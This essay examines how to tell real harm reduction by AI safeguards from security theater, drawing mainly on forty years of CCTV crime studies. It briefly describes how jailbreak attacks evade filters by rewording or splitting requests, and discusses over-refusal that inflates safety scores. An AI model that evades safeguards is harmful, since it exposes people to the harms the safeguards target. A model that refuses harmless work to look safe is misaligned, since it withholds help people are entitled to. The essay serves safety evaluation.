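# Distinguishing real safety gains from security theater in deployed AI safeguards

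## What it means for a safeguard to reduce harm

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using an AI service, such as a chatbot or image generator, to do harm, or from being harmed by it. Common safeguards include filters on what users type or what the model writes, usage limits, warnings and account bans. Developers usually report how often a safeguard intervenes, for example by counting refused requests or closed accounts. These counts don't show whether fewer people came to harm, which requires different evidence. Criminologists faced the same problem with surveillance cameras, and their studies are the nearest model for measuring whether AI safeguards reduce harm.

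Liu, Ying and colleagues (2026) make a typical claim about SafeHarbor, a research system for guarding AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). They report that it refused more than 93% of harmful requests, while its best usefulness score on harmless tasks, with GPT-4o as the underlying model, was 63.6%. If a company announced the 93% figure, many readers would conclude that 93% of the harm was gone.

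A 93% refusal rate on test prompts doesn't show that a safeguard reduces harm, because nobody behind those prompts was planning to hurt anyone. A real person who is refused might reword the request, open a different chatbot, search the web or lose interest. Some of the people making such requests would be novelists or students with no harmful plans. The refusal rate would also be the same whether the 7% of prompts that weren't refused were the mildest in the set or the most dangerous.

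The percentage of attacks that succeed depends on what counts as a success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares several rules that researchers use when they try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Under one, an attack succeeds if the reply contains none of 37 refusal phrases, so a rambling, useless answer can count. Under another, a second AI model grades the reply for harm from 1 to 5, and any grade of 3 or higher counts. The strictest rule counts only a 5. The percentage can also be distorted when the grading model refuses to grade a reply, as it did for 240 of 8,003 replies in tests for *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026). A second grader judged 167 of those 240 to be harmful, and scoring them all as safe would have understated the attackers' success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points per defense.

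### From a blocked request to a prevented harm

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for an email that will trick pensioners out of their savings, and a filter blocks the request. This protects a pensioner only if the fraudster goes without the help, then gives up the plan, and the plan would otherwise have worked. Any of these three conditions can fail.

Blocking a request does not always stop the user from getting help. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, notes that users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. If a fraudster asks for a scam email eleven times and only the last attempt succeeds, the safeguard has blocked 91% of the requests without keeping the email from the fraudster.

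A filter can also block the wrong requests. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examined a filter that reads a harmfulness score from inside the model and blocks the highest-scoring prompts. With no filtering, 27% of prompts produced harmful text. When the filter blocked half the prompts, 42% of the rest did. Harmful answers therefore fell from 27 to 21 per 100 prompts, a reduction of about a fifth. Blocking half the prompts at random would have left 13 or 14. The filter did worse than random blocking because the attacks that worked tended to score low.

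Counting bypasses can also overstate harm, because the model may give a poor answer to a request that gets past a filter, or the user may fail to act on it successfully. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers AI systems that act in a physical environment, therefore uses two measures. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe instructions that the safeguard never interrupts, and the hazard success rate is the share that end in the dangerous result. The hazard success rate is typically lower.

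If the chatbot really does withhold the email, how much this hinders the fraudster depends on what other resources they have. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with their other resources. If 60% of novices could write a convincing scam email with the chatbot and 55% could with a search engine, the uplift is five percentage points, the most that a perfect filter on the chatbot could remove. For models that anyone can download, Bengio and colleagues describe the related idea of "marginal risk", which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

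A safeguard may move harm to another place, tool, method, time or target instead of stopping it, which is called displacement. For example, a fraudster refused by one chatbot may get the same email from another. A safeguard may also reduce harm outside the service that uses it, which is called diffusion of benefit. If news of account bans at one company persuades fraudsters that every chatbot is monitored, scams also fall at companies that did nothing. A study of only the service with the safeguard would miss both effects, so it would overrate the safeguard when harm is displaced and underrate it when the benefit spreads.

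People also need time to find ways around a safeguard. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of research on protecting young people from harm by AI, found no paper that had evaluated a safeguard after users had a chance to adapt to it. This gap matters especially in this field because, as the review points out, the teenagers the safeguards protect are also the people trying to get past them.

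A safeguard can stop a harmful plan without reducing harm, because many plans would have failed anyway. For example, a filter might refuse to help a fraudster write an email, and the fraudster might give up. If the email would have gone straight into spam folders, the filter didn't prevent any harm.

### Counting the harm, or something near it

An outcome measure counts the harm itself. For the scam emails, that would be the number of people defrauded or the money they lost. A proxy measure counts something thought to track the harm, such as refused requests or banned accounts. Companies publish proxies because they are quick and inexpensive to collect. A proxy that has been checked against outcomes can be good enough to use, but an unchecked one may not track the harm at all. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when cars that detected a laboratory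 test switched into a clean mode, then emitted nitrogen oxides on the road at 40 times the level the United States allowed. The test result was a proxy for the pollution people breathed.

Refusals are an especially weak proxy for harm reduction because a service can raise them by refusing everything, and "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe" (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested four very different models on requests disguised in code. Their scores on the harmful requests were within 0.08 of each other, so the models would have looked about equal on a test of harmful requests alone. On harmless requests in the same disguise, their scores spread across two-thirds of the possible range, because some models reacted to the disguise and others to what the request asked for.

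An average can hide where a safeguard still fails. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) describes a safeguard for AI agents that cut successful attacks from 479 to 105 in 1,050 attempts, a reduction of 78%. Of the 105 attacks that still worked, 57 involved the computer's file system, 41 involved finance and 7 involved telecom. A bank considering the system would learn little from the overall 78% and would want the figure for finance.

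### What would have happened anyway

A safeguard reduces harm if less harm occurs with it than would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the safeguard (the counterfactual), so researchers estimate it from a comparison group of similar people, places or services that don't have the safeguard. For the scam filter, the comparison group might be a rival chatbot with the same kind of users and no filter.

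The comparison is easy in a laboratory, where researchers can run the same attacks on an undefended copy of the model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards this way. Attacks on the undefended model succeeded 74% of the time. One safeguard, a separate "guard" model that screens the text, reduced that to 3%. With five of the other six, the success rate was within the margin of error of having no safeguard.

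In deployment, there is no copy of the system without the safeguard to compare against. Comparing harm before and after the safeguard was introduced can mislead, because a decline may have other causes. Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, gives an example in *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007), though he uses it to make another point. He describes a maternity ward where every newborn wore an electronic ankle bracelet that set off an alarm at the door. Infant abductions in the United States had fallen sharply in recent years, so a hospital that compared its figures before and after buying bracelets could easily have credited the bracelets. Schneier attributes the decline mostly to education programs at hospitals.

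Suppose a chatbot company adds a scam filter, and reports of fraud fall from 1,000 a month to 600. Over the same months, reports at a similar company without a filter fall from 1,000 to 650 because the police have broken up a large fraud ring. If the first company credits its filter with the whole drop of 400 reports a month, it will overestimate the filter's effect. Subtracting the other company's drop of 350 leaves an estimated effect of about 50.

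Before-and-after comparisons of AI services are unreliable for other reasons too. Companies often add a safeguard just after a scandal, when harm is unusually high and would probably have fallen anyway. They may also replace the model or change the abuse-reporting form in the same month. The comparison can also hide a safeguard's success, because total harm can still rise if the number of users doubles in a year.

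A single comparison can still mislead by chance, so researchers use meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, such as ten trials of the same warning message on ten websites, into an average effect. The average depends on which studies are included. If six trials found that the warning helped, four found that it did nothing, and only the six were published in journals, the average will overstate the warning's benefit. This distortion is called publication bias, and companies can also produce it by choosing which of their own tests to release.

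### Security theater

Schneier says he coined the phrase "security theater" in 2003 (*Entries Tagged "security theater"*). In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), he defined it as measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. His examples include the guards who check photo identification in office lobbies, though nobody has explained what the check protects against, and the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He also argues that a government wastes its money if it spends billions defending railways and terrorists bomb a shopping mall instead.

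After 2007, Schneier was never wholly hostile to security theater. In his essay on the ankle bracelets, he concedes that reassurance can be worth having when people feel less safe than they are. About 233 infants had been abducted in 22 years, in a country with some four million births a year, and Schneier calculates the risk as one in 375,000. New mothers feared abduction far more than that risk justified, and a cheap bracelet brought their fear closer to the facts. But he also warns that too much theater makes people feel safer than they are, and he thinks politicians and corporations usually use it that way. For AI safeguards, this danger probably matters more than the benefit of reassurance. A parent who trusts a chatbot's protections for children may stop supervising the child's use of it, and if the protections don't work, the child is worse off than with none.

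In 2007 Schneier defined security theater by its purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure," but his 2009 definition is about effect. Effect is the better test because outsiders can rarely establish what a company intended, and a measure that began as public relations may turn out to work. Schneier and John Kelsey add, in a 2025 paper excerpted on Schneier's blog, that useless measures can be rational for the people who choose them, because an organization may need to show regulators, customers or a jury that it did all that could be done, even if little could be done.

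A safeguard can be leaky without being security theater. Schneier argued in 2022 that easily forged paper vaccination cards were good policy, because the aim was for most people to comply, and a few cheats would do little damage. He would not accept the same weakness in a system guarding nuclear missiles. Similarly, a chatbot filter that any expert can evade might stop a good deal of casual fraud but be nearly useless against a determined specialist.

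### Shown to work, shown not to work, untested

A safeguard has been shown to work if an outcome measure fell relative to a sound comparison group, and shown not to work if a study large enough to detect a worthwhile effect found none. Otherwise it is untested, and may or may not work. A new warning message with a million views is untested if nobody has measured its effect on harm. A safeguard whose only trial was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none is also effectively untested. Only a safeguard that has been shown not to work but still reassures people should be called theater. In an August 2026 post about clothing meant to fool facial recognition, Schneier wrote, "Without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology." It is reasonable not to trust an untested safeguard, but the lack of testing doesn't show that it fails.

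Showing that a safeguard works takes more evidence than showing that it can fail. Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that a single successful attack proves some harm remains possible, whereas showing that little harm remains takes evidence about the whole system. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a successful attack as an upper bound on a model's robustness and a mathematical certificate as a lower bound, which holds only for the kinds of attack the certificate covers. The paper's certificates do not extend to an entire deployed system or to attackers who adapt later. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that testing a model on its own does not establish how a service built on it will behave.

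A safeguard with a known hole can still reduce harm. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) discusses a proof that no filter can be free of errors, but notes that the proof does not determine how likely a successful attack is or what it would cost, which have to be measured. Testing only one component can also make a system look less safe than it is. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) ran known attacks against safety filters as well as models, and at least one filter detected nearly every technique, so earlier tests may have overstated how often the attacks would succeed in practice.

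There is little evidence about how effective safeguards are in whole systems across diverse real-world uses, according to Bengio and colleagues, who call this a key challenge for policymakers. They add that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. They rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks defeat them. But a regulator who wants to know whether a particular company's filter has reduced fraud, abuse or other harm to people will usually have to start by treating its effect as untested.

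## What forty years of camera studies found

Britain installed surveillance cameras long before anyone had good evidence that they reduced crime. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of closed-circuit television (CCTV) systems at about 100 in 1990 and, less than two decades later, more than four million. For about a decade, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, put more than three-quarters of its crime prevention spending into cameras. *Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime* (Welsh and Farrington, 2008) reports a concern that this funding was based partly on a handful of apparently successful schemes, usually evaluated without a comparison area.

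Some criminologists suspected what Schneier would later call security theater. Painter and Tilley wrote in 1999 that officials expected political benefits from doing something visible about crime. That same year, Pease asked "where rigorous standards went into the headlong rush to CCTV deployment."

Brandon Welsh and David Farrington collected the existing evaluations through systematic reviews, setting rules for what counts as a sound study and then searching for every study that met them. *Crime prevention effects of closed circuit television* (Welsh and Farrington, 2002) found 22, and their 2008 update found 44. The Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention funded the third review, which Welsh and Farrington carried out with Eric Piza and Amanda Thomas. The council's edition, *CCTV and Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2018), lists 80 studies, 76 of which went into the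 averages in the 2019 article.

### Which studies qualified

*CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023), written for the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity, sets out the 2019 review's rules for including studies. Cameras had to be the main measure under study. The researchers had to count crimes, so a survey of whether shoppers felt safer would not qualify. They had to give counts from before and after the cameras arrived, both for the area with cameras and for a comparison area. Each area also needed at least 20 crimes beforehand, because with fewer, a few incidents can look like a trend. Welsh and Farrington thought 20 was probably too low, but they didn't want to exclude studies unless the numbers were clearly inadequate.

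In 2002 Welsh and Farrington rejected 24 evaluations, 17 because they had no comparison area and another four because their comparison area was too different from the area with cameras. Some of the rejected evaluations reported large drops in crime. At a station car park in Lewisham, London, vehicle crimes fell 75%, from 24 to 6. But the evaluation covered only four months, publicity accompanied the cameras, and nobody checked what happened over the same months in car parks without cameras.

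Using a comparison area can shrink or reverse an apparent success. In the London borough of Sutton, vehicle crimes fell by 57% in three car parks with cameras, but they also fell by 36% in the rest of the police sector. Relative to the rest of the sector, the fall in the car parks was about a third. In Cambridge, police-recorded crime fell by 14% in the city center after 30 cameras were installed, but it fell by 27% in a secondary shopping area without street cameras.

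Counts from before the cameras went up matter too, because the two areas rarely start out alike. In interviews in Cambridge before the installation, 26% of people in the area due to get cameras said they had been victims of insults, threats, assault or mugging in the past year, against 11% in the comparison area. Researchers who looked only at the period afterward would have found far more victims near the cameras and might have blamed the cameras.

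### From four counts to one ratio

The reviewers needed a measure of effect that they could calculate for every study, and the only figures that every study regularly supplied were four counts of crimes. Suppose a town has these:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Area with cameras | 200 | 150 |
| Area without cameras | 200 | 190 |

Crime fell by 5% in the area without cameras. With the same 5% fall, the camera area would have had 190 crimes instead of 150, so the estimated effect is 40 fewer crimes, or 21% of the expected 190. Welsh and Farrington express this as a "relative effect size", which multiplies the counts diagonally and here gives (200 × 190) / (150 × 200) = 1.27. A ratio of 1 means that crime changed by the same proportion in both areas, and a ratio above 1 favors the cameras. Subtracting 1/1.27 from 1 converts the ratio back into a percentage, which is again 21%.

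Crime counts vary from year to year, so the reviewers also need to know how far chance could have moved the ratio. They work with its natural logarithm, which treats a doubling and a halving as changes of equal size. If crimes occur independently and at random, the variance of that logarithm is the sum of the four counts' reciprocals, 1/200 + 1/150 + 1/200 + 1/190, or about 0.022. Its square root is 0.148. Adding and subtracting 1.96 times that figure, then converting back from logarithms, gives a 95% interval from about 0.95 to 1.69.

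In percentages, the data are consistent with anything from a 41% fall in crime to a rise of 5 or 6%. The interval includes 1, which would mean no change, so the result is not statistically significant. The 21% fall could be luck, and this study alone can't show whether the cameras reduced crime. If every count were ten times larger and the percentages stayed the same, the interval would narrow to between 1.16 and 1.39, and luck would be a poor explanation.

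Even that calculation understates the uncertainty, because crimes don't occur independently. One prolific burglar leaving prison can add dozens of burglaries to a neighborhood. Welsh and Farrington therefore multiplied each count's contribution to the variance by a factor of 0.0008 times the count plus 1.2, which came from monthly crime figures in earlier camera studies. For the town above, the correction widens the interval to between 0.90 and 1.77.

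### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis averages these ratios, weighting each study by 1 divided by its variance, so a study with thousands of crimes counts for much more than one with dozens. Suppose a second town had ten times as many crimes and its cameras made no difference, giving a ratio of 1. A plain average of the two logarithms would put the reduction in crime at 11%. With weights, the large town counts almost eleven times as much as the small one, and the estimate drops to 2%.

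That weighting assumes that cameras have the same true effect everywhere and only chance separates the results. When the results differ by more than chance would explain, reviewers use a random-effects model, which evens out the weights by adding an estimate of the real variation between places to every study's variance. A standard version of the formula moves the estimate for the two towns from 2% to about 7%. In 2008 Welsh and Farrington used a statistical test to choose between the models, and most of their averages needed random effects.

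Gaffney and colleagues attribute 86.4% of the variation in results across the 76 studies in the 2019 review to real differences rather than chance. That share is very high, and it means the average describes a mixture of places where cameras reduced crime a lot and places where they did little or nothing. Three of the 76 studies found a statistically significant increase in crime.

### Where cameras reduced crime

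Piza and colleagues found that crime fell by an average of 13% in places with cameras compared with places without them. The table gives that result and the main breakdowns, with the ratios and intervals that Gaffney and colleagues list.

| Group of studies | Studies | Ratio (95% interval) | Average change in crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crime, all settings | 76 | 1.14 (1.07 to 1.22) | 13% fall |
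| Car parks | 8 | 1.59 (1.05 to 2.39) | 37% fall |
| Drug crime | 6 | 1.25 (1.01 to 1.55) | 20% fall |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.34) | 14% fall |
| Property crime | 22 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.32) | 14% fall |
| Violent crime | 29 | 1.05 (0.95 to 1.16) | Not significant |
| Cameras alone | 36 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.18) | Not significant |
| Cameras and one other measure | 26 | 1.08 (0.98 to 1.18) | Not significant |
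| Cameras and several other measures | 14 | 1.51 (1.22 to 1.88) | 34% fall |

Gaffney and colleagues put the overall fall in crime at about 10% because they treat the ratio as an odds ratio, which requires an assumption about how common crime is. The ratio compares counts directly and needs no such assumption, so 13% is the better estimate.

The average reduction in crime has changed as the evidence has grown. It was 4% in 2002, from 18 studies, and 16% in the second round, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*. The estimate for car parks rose from 41% to 51%, then fell to 37%. Car parks have shown the largest reduction in every round, but its size remains very uncertain, with the interval in the table running from 5% to 58%. The benefit may also fade. In Hartlepool, in northern England, car thefts dropped by 59% in covered car parks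 with cameras and by 16% in those without, but the advantage shrank over the 24 months of the study. The average follow-up in the 2019 review was only about 17 months.

Crime fell less in residential areas, by 12% across 16 studies. The 33 studies of town and city centers showed no significant effect overall. Seven of them found that crime fell and three that it rose, according to *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015, updated 2021), a summary by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. None of the four public transport studies found a significant effect either, though four studies are too few to show much.

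Piza and colleagues also tried a calculation more favorable to cameras. Many studies tracked several types of crime, and the main analysis averaged the results within each study. When the reviewers instead used only the largest effect from each study, they found that cameras cut crime in town centers by 17%. Piza told the trade publication SecurityWorldMarket (*CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*, 2018) that cameras will therefore work in town centers only when "the maximum potential effect is achievable."

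That reading seems to overstate the cameras' effect. If cameras do nothing and a study tracks four unrelated types of crime, each as likely to rise as to fall, the chance that at least one falls is 94%. Picking the largest effect will therefore nearly always make the cameras look successful. The reviewers presented the 17% as an upper bound, and it should be used only as one. An AI company that tracks fraud, harassment, self-harm and malware, and then announces whichever fell most, would be making the same calculation without saying that the result is an upper bound.

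Cameras may still reduce violence, even though the result was not significant. The interval allows anything from a 5% rise to a 14% fall. A large effect looks unlikely, but these 29 studies can't rule out a 10% fall, which would be worth having.

Police records also measure violence imperfectly, since cameras may lead the police to record assaults they would otherwise have missed. Over two years in Cardiff, hospital emergency departments recorded 11.5% fewer assaults after cameras went up, while the police recorded 20.8% more. In Rhyl, another Welsh town, the hospital figure rose by 46% and the police figure fell by 24%. Welsh and Farrington excluded both evaluations because neither had a comparison area, so they provide little evidence about whether cameras work. But they do show that hospital and police records can lead to opposite conclusions about the same streets.

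A later study of several British sites, which did include comparison areas, also found that hospital figures were better where cameras were installed but police figures were not. The researchers argued that officers were learning of more fights and reaching them before anyone needed a hospital. If they were right, police-recorded violence is a proxy that can get worse as the outcome improves. Similarly, reports of abuse on an AI service could rise while actual abuse falls, after the company makes its reporting button easier to find.

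### Monitoring, and what else came with the cameras

Criminologists call camera monitoring active when an operator watches live, and passive when the system records footage that someone can consult later. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *CCTV* (2017) noted that earlier meta-analyses had not compared the two. The 2019 review did, and found that crime fell by 15% under active monitoring. Passive monitoring had close to no effect, with a ratio of 1.02 and an interval from 0.95 to 1.08.

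Live monitoring should work better if an operator who sees a fight starting can send an officer. But in a study of 13 English schemes that Gaffney and colleagues summarize, control rooms often had no direct line to the police. Operators watched crimes happen and then dialed the public emergency number, where their calls got no priority.

The comparison of active with passive systems is also partly a comparison of Britain with everywhere else. Of the 34 British evaluations, 30 were of actively monitored systems, and the other four didn't specify the type of monitoring. British schemes also did better than average, with a ratio of 1.26, or a fall of about 21%. The averages alone can't show whether live monitoring explains Britain's better results or something else about Britain makes live monitoring look so good.

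The same problem affects the finding on packages. Crime fell by 34% where cameras were combined with several other measures, such as better lighting, fencing and security guards. Where cameras were used alone or with just one other measure, the effect was not significant. But 12 of the 14 package evaluations were British. All six car park schemes in the 2008 review also combined cameras with other measures, and five of the six targeted only vehicle crime. The findings that cameras work in car parks, in packages and in Britain are based largely on the same successful schemes.

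It is also unclear how much of the 34% fall came from the cameras. Lights and fences might have caused most of it, or each measure might have worked only alongside the others. Welsh and Farrington asked as early as 2002 whether the car park schemes succeeded because they combined several measures against one kind of crime. The question is still worth asking, and the College of Policing notes that nobody had tested any of the proposed explanations for how cameras reduce crime. For cameras alone, the estimated fall is about 8% and just misses statistical significance, so it would be wrong either to say that cameras do nothing by themselves or to credit them with the full 34%.

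AI companies face this difficulty whenever they release a new filter, a warning and a stricter ban policy together. A fall in harm relative to a good comparison group would be evidence that the release as a whole worked. To learn which parts reduced harm and which only inconvenienced users, companies would have to introduce them separately.

### Looking for the studies nobody published

Publication bias could have inflated all of these averages. Reviewers can check for it by looking for the gap that missing studies would leave.

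The usual tool for detecting unpublished studies is a funnel plot, which shows each study as a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical. Large studies cluster near the top because chance affects their results little, while small studies spread out widely at the bottom. If no studies are missing, the dots form a roughly symmetrical funnel, since chance should raise the results of as many small studies as it lowers. If small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, one of the bottom corners is empty.

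Trim-and-fill uses the funnel plot to calculate a corrected average. The method removes the most favorable small studies until the funnel looks symmetrical, then finds the center of the remaining studies. It puts the removed studies back, adds an imaginary mirror image of each on the unfavorable side, and recalculates the average. Suppose the center is a 10% fall in crime, and one small study with no counterpart found a 30% fall. The method adds an imaginary study in which crime rose by about 16%, the mirror image on the logarithmic scale. If the average barely changes, missing studies are less of a worry. If it drops to zero, the original finding may be due entirely to what researchers chose to publish.

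A funnel plot can be lopsided even when no results have been withheld, though. A single car park usually has far fewer crimes than a town center, so car park studies tend to sit low on the plot, and they also tend to show the largest benefits. This alone could make a plot of all 76 studies lean toward success. Trim-and-fill would then wrongly adjust for a real difference between car parks and town centers. Plotting each setting separately would avoid this, but eight car park studies are too few to show much of a shape.

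Piza and colleagues checked for publication bias. The College of Policing judged the check sufficient, and Gaffney and colleagues also mention it, but neither reports whether the average shrank, so a policymaker who relies on these two appraisals won't know what the check found.

The McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *CCTV surveillance found to be a key tool in crime prevention* reports that 55.3% of the papers in the review came from the "grey literature", meaning reports that did not appear in journals or academic books. This is somewhat reassuring because failures are more likely to appear there. A government agency may release a dull result that a journal would reject. But a police force can withhold an embarrassing evaluation, and no database search will find it. The 2019 update also searched only for studies in English, whereas the earlier reviews had accepted any language.

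### Why appraisers disagree about the same review

Several organizations have graded the 2019 review by Piza and colleagues, with very different results. The College of Policing rates the evidence for an overall reduction in crime as very strong. The McMaster Health Forum, a Canadian research center, gave the review 8 out of 11. 3ie, an international organization that promotes evaluations of public programs, assigns it "low" confidence, and gave the same grade to *Public Area CCTV and Crime Prevention* (Welsh and Farrington, 2009), the journal version of the second review.

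Much of the disagreement arises because the appraisers checked different things. The College checked whether the search was thorough and the statistics valid, and concluded that the reviewers had been systematic enough to rule out most forms of bias. McMaster used AMSTAR, a checklist for systematic reviews that awards a point for each of 11 good practices, so a review can miss three and still score well. Under the newer AMSTAR2, a single serious failing can lower the overall grade even if the rest of the review is good.

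3ie's entry gives no reasons for its grade. Gaffney and colleagues also graded the review "low", using a modified AMSTAR2, and published their answers to all eight questions. They faulted the review for not showing that two people had independently selected the studies and extracted the data, a routine protection against mistakes. They also faulted it for having no table describing the included studies, which makes it harder to check, for instance, how many of the successful packages were in car parks.

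Two of their other criticisms look weak. Their scoring guide gives a "yes" on bias if a review discusses any source of bias, including publication bias, and a "yes" on variation between studies if it reports a statistic for that variation. By Gaffney and colleagues' own account, the review did both, but they scored it "no" on each. Correcting those two answers would give the review four passes, three failures and a partial pass, which is a better record than "low" suggests.

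Gaffney and colleagues still call the review the best available evidence on cameras and crime. That is compatible with a low grade, because these checklists mostly measure how carefully reviewers did their work and how fully they reported it, and less whether the original camera studies were any good. On the quality of those studies, Gaffney and colleagues make the more serious complaint that the review pools randomized trials with weaker designs without giving the number of each behind its averages for violence or for crime as a whole.

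## How study design and displacement change the camera results

Cities tend to install cameras where crime has recently gone up. This makes the cameras hard to evaluate, because crime in a place chosen after a bad year is likely to change the next year with or without them. Alexandrie (2017), in *Surveillance cameras and crime*, quotes a warning from the economists Stutzer and Zehnder that the resulting error can make cameras look either more or less effective than they are.

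Suppose a town has ten car parks that each average 100 thefts a year. One has 120 by bad luck, and the council gives it cameras. Even if the cameras do nothing, thefts there will probably return to about 100, a 17% fall. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary count to follow an unusually high or low one. A comparison area doesn't necessarily correct for it. If the council compares this car park with one that had 100 thefts in both years, Welsh and Farrington's ratio comes out at 1.2, which wrongly suggests that the cameras reduced theft.

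Now suppose the 120 thefts were part of a rising trend rather than bad luck. A nightclub has opened next door, and as it gets busier, thefts would reach 150 without cameras. Cameras that prevent a tenth of them bring the figure down to 135, still 12.5% more than the year before. If thefts in the comparison car park don't change, the cameras seem to have increased theft. The economist Mikael Priks describes this problem in *Economist: surveillance cameras have resulted in less crime in urban environments*, an article from the Swedish research institute SNS. He says authorities usually act where crime is rising, so the underlying trend can hide the effect of their actions.

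### Thirteen English schemes

In *Assessing the impact of CCTV*, Gill and Spriggs (2005) evaluated 13 schemes for the Home Office, the same ones whose control rooms often had no direct line to the police. Crime fell in six of the 13 camera systems for which they had crime figures, but only two did better than their comparison areas by more than chance could easily explain.

One of the two, which Gill and Spriggs call City Outskirts, covered housing, a park, light industry and a hospital in the Midlands. Crime there fell by 28%, with a ratio of 1.38. But recorded crime had jumped in the year before the cameras were installed, around the time the Home Office changed its rules for counting crimes, and afterward it returned to its earlier downward trend. The area also got new lighting while crime was falling. The cameras may deserve some credit, since crime fell faster there than in the rest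 of the police division, but the figures can't show how much.

The other success, Hawkeye, is much more convincing. It put cameras in 60 station car parks in and around north London. In the 58 that Gill and Spriggs evaluated, vehicle crimes fell from 794 to 214 in a year, or 73%, while the railway police's figure for England fell by 10%. Crime fell steadily as cameras began operating in more car parks, and most of the improvements to fences and other security came later, when crime was already low.

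Hawkeye also allows a rough check for regression to the mean. Gill and Spriggs sorted the car parks by how much crime each had suffered per parking space in the year before installation:

| Car parks | Vehicle crimes before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 555 | 111 | 80% fall |
| Medium risk | 190 | 72 | 62% fall |
| Low risk | 49 | 31 | 37% fall |

The high-risk group will have included some car parks that had just had an unusually bad year, so regression to the mean alone would make its fall in crime look larger. The larger fall therefore does not establish that cameras work best where crime is worst. But regression would also push crime up in the low-risk group, and crime fell there too. This counts against regression as the whole explanation, although the low-risk fall was not statistically significant.

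In one scheme, which Gill and Spriggs call Borough, staff could move the cameras between lampposts. Crime there rose significantly more than in the comparison area. It also rose in the surrounding streets, then returned to its earlier level both there and in Borough. Gill and Spriggs think something other than the cameras probably caused the rise.

Excluding Hawkeye, which measured only vehicle crime, the average ratio was 1.02, with an interval of 0.14 either side. Gill and Spriggs note that the results cluster around 1, as they would if cameras had no effect. But the interval runs from a 14% rise in crime to a 14% fall, so it also includes the 13% average reduction that Piza and colleagues later reported. The estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a modest benefit from none. The comparisons were also weaker than planned, because only seven schemes had a suitable comparison area and most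 of the others had to be compared with the wider police division.

To count as security theater, the other cameras would have had to reassure people, and the evidence that they did is also poor. Gill and Spriggs surveyed 12 areas before and after installation. People felt safer afterward in all but one, but no area's improvement was significantly greater than the comparison area's. Residents who knew about the cameras worried about crime more often than those who didn't, perhaps because worried people are more likely to notice cameras. Even so, more than 70% of respondents supported the cameras in every area but one.

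### Seven stronger studies

Researchers can avoid selective placement by assigning cameras at random. Places recovering from a bad year then tend to end up in both groups, and their recovery largely cancels out. If random assignment isn't possible, a natural experiment may work almost as well. For example, when slow permits or late deliveries determine which stations get cameras first, the stations still waiting make a good comparison group.

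Alexandrie, then research director of the Swedish organization SNOS, found two randomized experiments and five natural ones. His review gives these results:

| Setting | What decided who got cameras | Change in crime | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 American stores | Random assignment | Razor blade theft down 73% | Not reported |
| 100 car parks, Washington, DC | Random assignment | No significant change | None found |
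| 19 street sites, San Francisco | Timing of installation | Property crime down about 30% | None found |
| 13 Swedish football stadiums | Permit and supply delays | Objects thrown onto the field down 64% | None found |
| 100 subway stations, Stockholm | Permit delays | Down 25% in the city center, no significant change overall | 15% of the prevented crimes moved nearby |
| 277 street sites, Montevideo | Sites not ranked by crime | Down 28% | Fully offset elsewhere in the city |
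| 587 street sites, Medellín | Permit and logistical delays | Down 24% | None found |

The Montevideo figures come from a 2016 draft that its authors later revised substantially.

In these seven studies, total crime fell by 24 to 28% in streets and central subway stations, where the older studies had found little reduction, but didn't fall in car parks, where the older studies had found the largest reduction. None of the seven found a fall in violent crime as a whole, which agrees with the pooled results.

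There are only seven studies, and some provide weak evidence. The store experiment covered only 25 shops, and employees made errors when counting the stock. In Priks's Stockholm study, whether the fall in robbery was statistically significant depended on how he set up his model.

### Why the car parks came out differently

La Vigne and Lowry (2011) ran the car park trial, described in *Evaluation of Camera Use to Prevent Crime in Commuter Parking Facilities*. They sorted Washington's commuter car parks into 50 pairs, matched on features such as size, type and crime in the surrounding area, and randomly chose one of each pair to get cameras. A year later, neither overall crime nor car crime was lower, according to a four-page summary, *Evaluation of Cameras to Prevent Crime in Commuter Parking Facilities* (2011).

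The trial's design was excellent, but the cameras were very limited. They took still photographs of cars leaving, and to save money the transit police made only one in three live and used dummies for the rest. Signs warned drivers that the system was recording license plates and exit times. According to the Justice Department's abstract of the trial, the police didn't use the cameras to investigate crimes or plan patrols, and nobody could watch the pictures from a central location. The trial therefore mostly tested whether signs and the sight of a camera would deter thieves.

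A dummy camera can deter theft if thieves believe it's real, so it isn't automatically security theater. In Washington, the deception apparently didn't work. But according to the abstract, preventing only a few crimes a month would have covered the system's cost, and the trial could have failed to detect a benefit that small.

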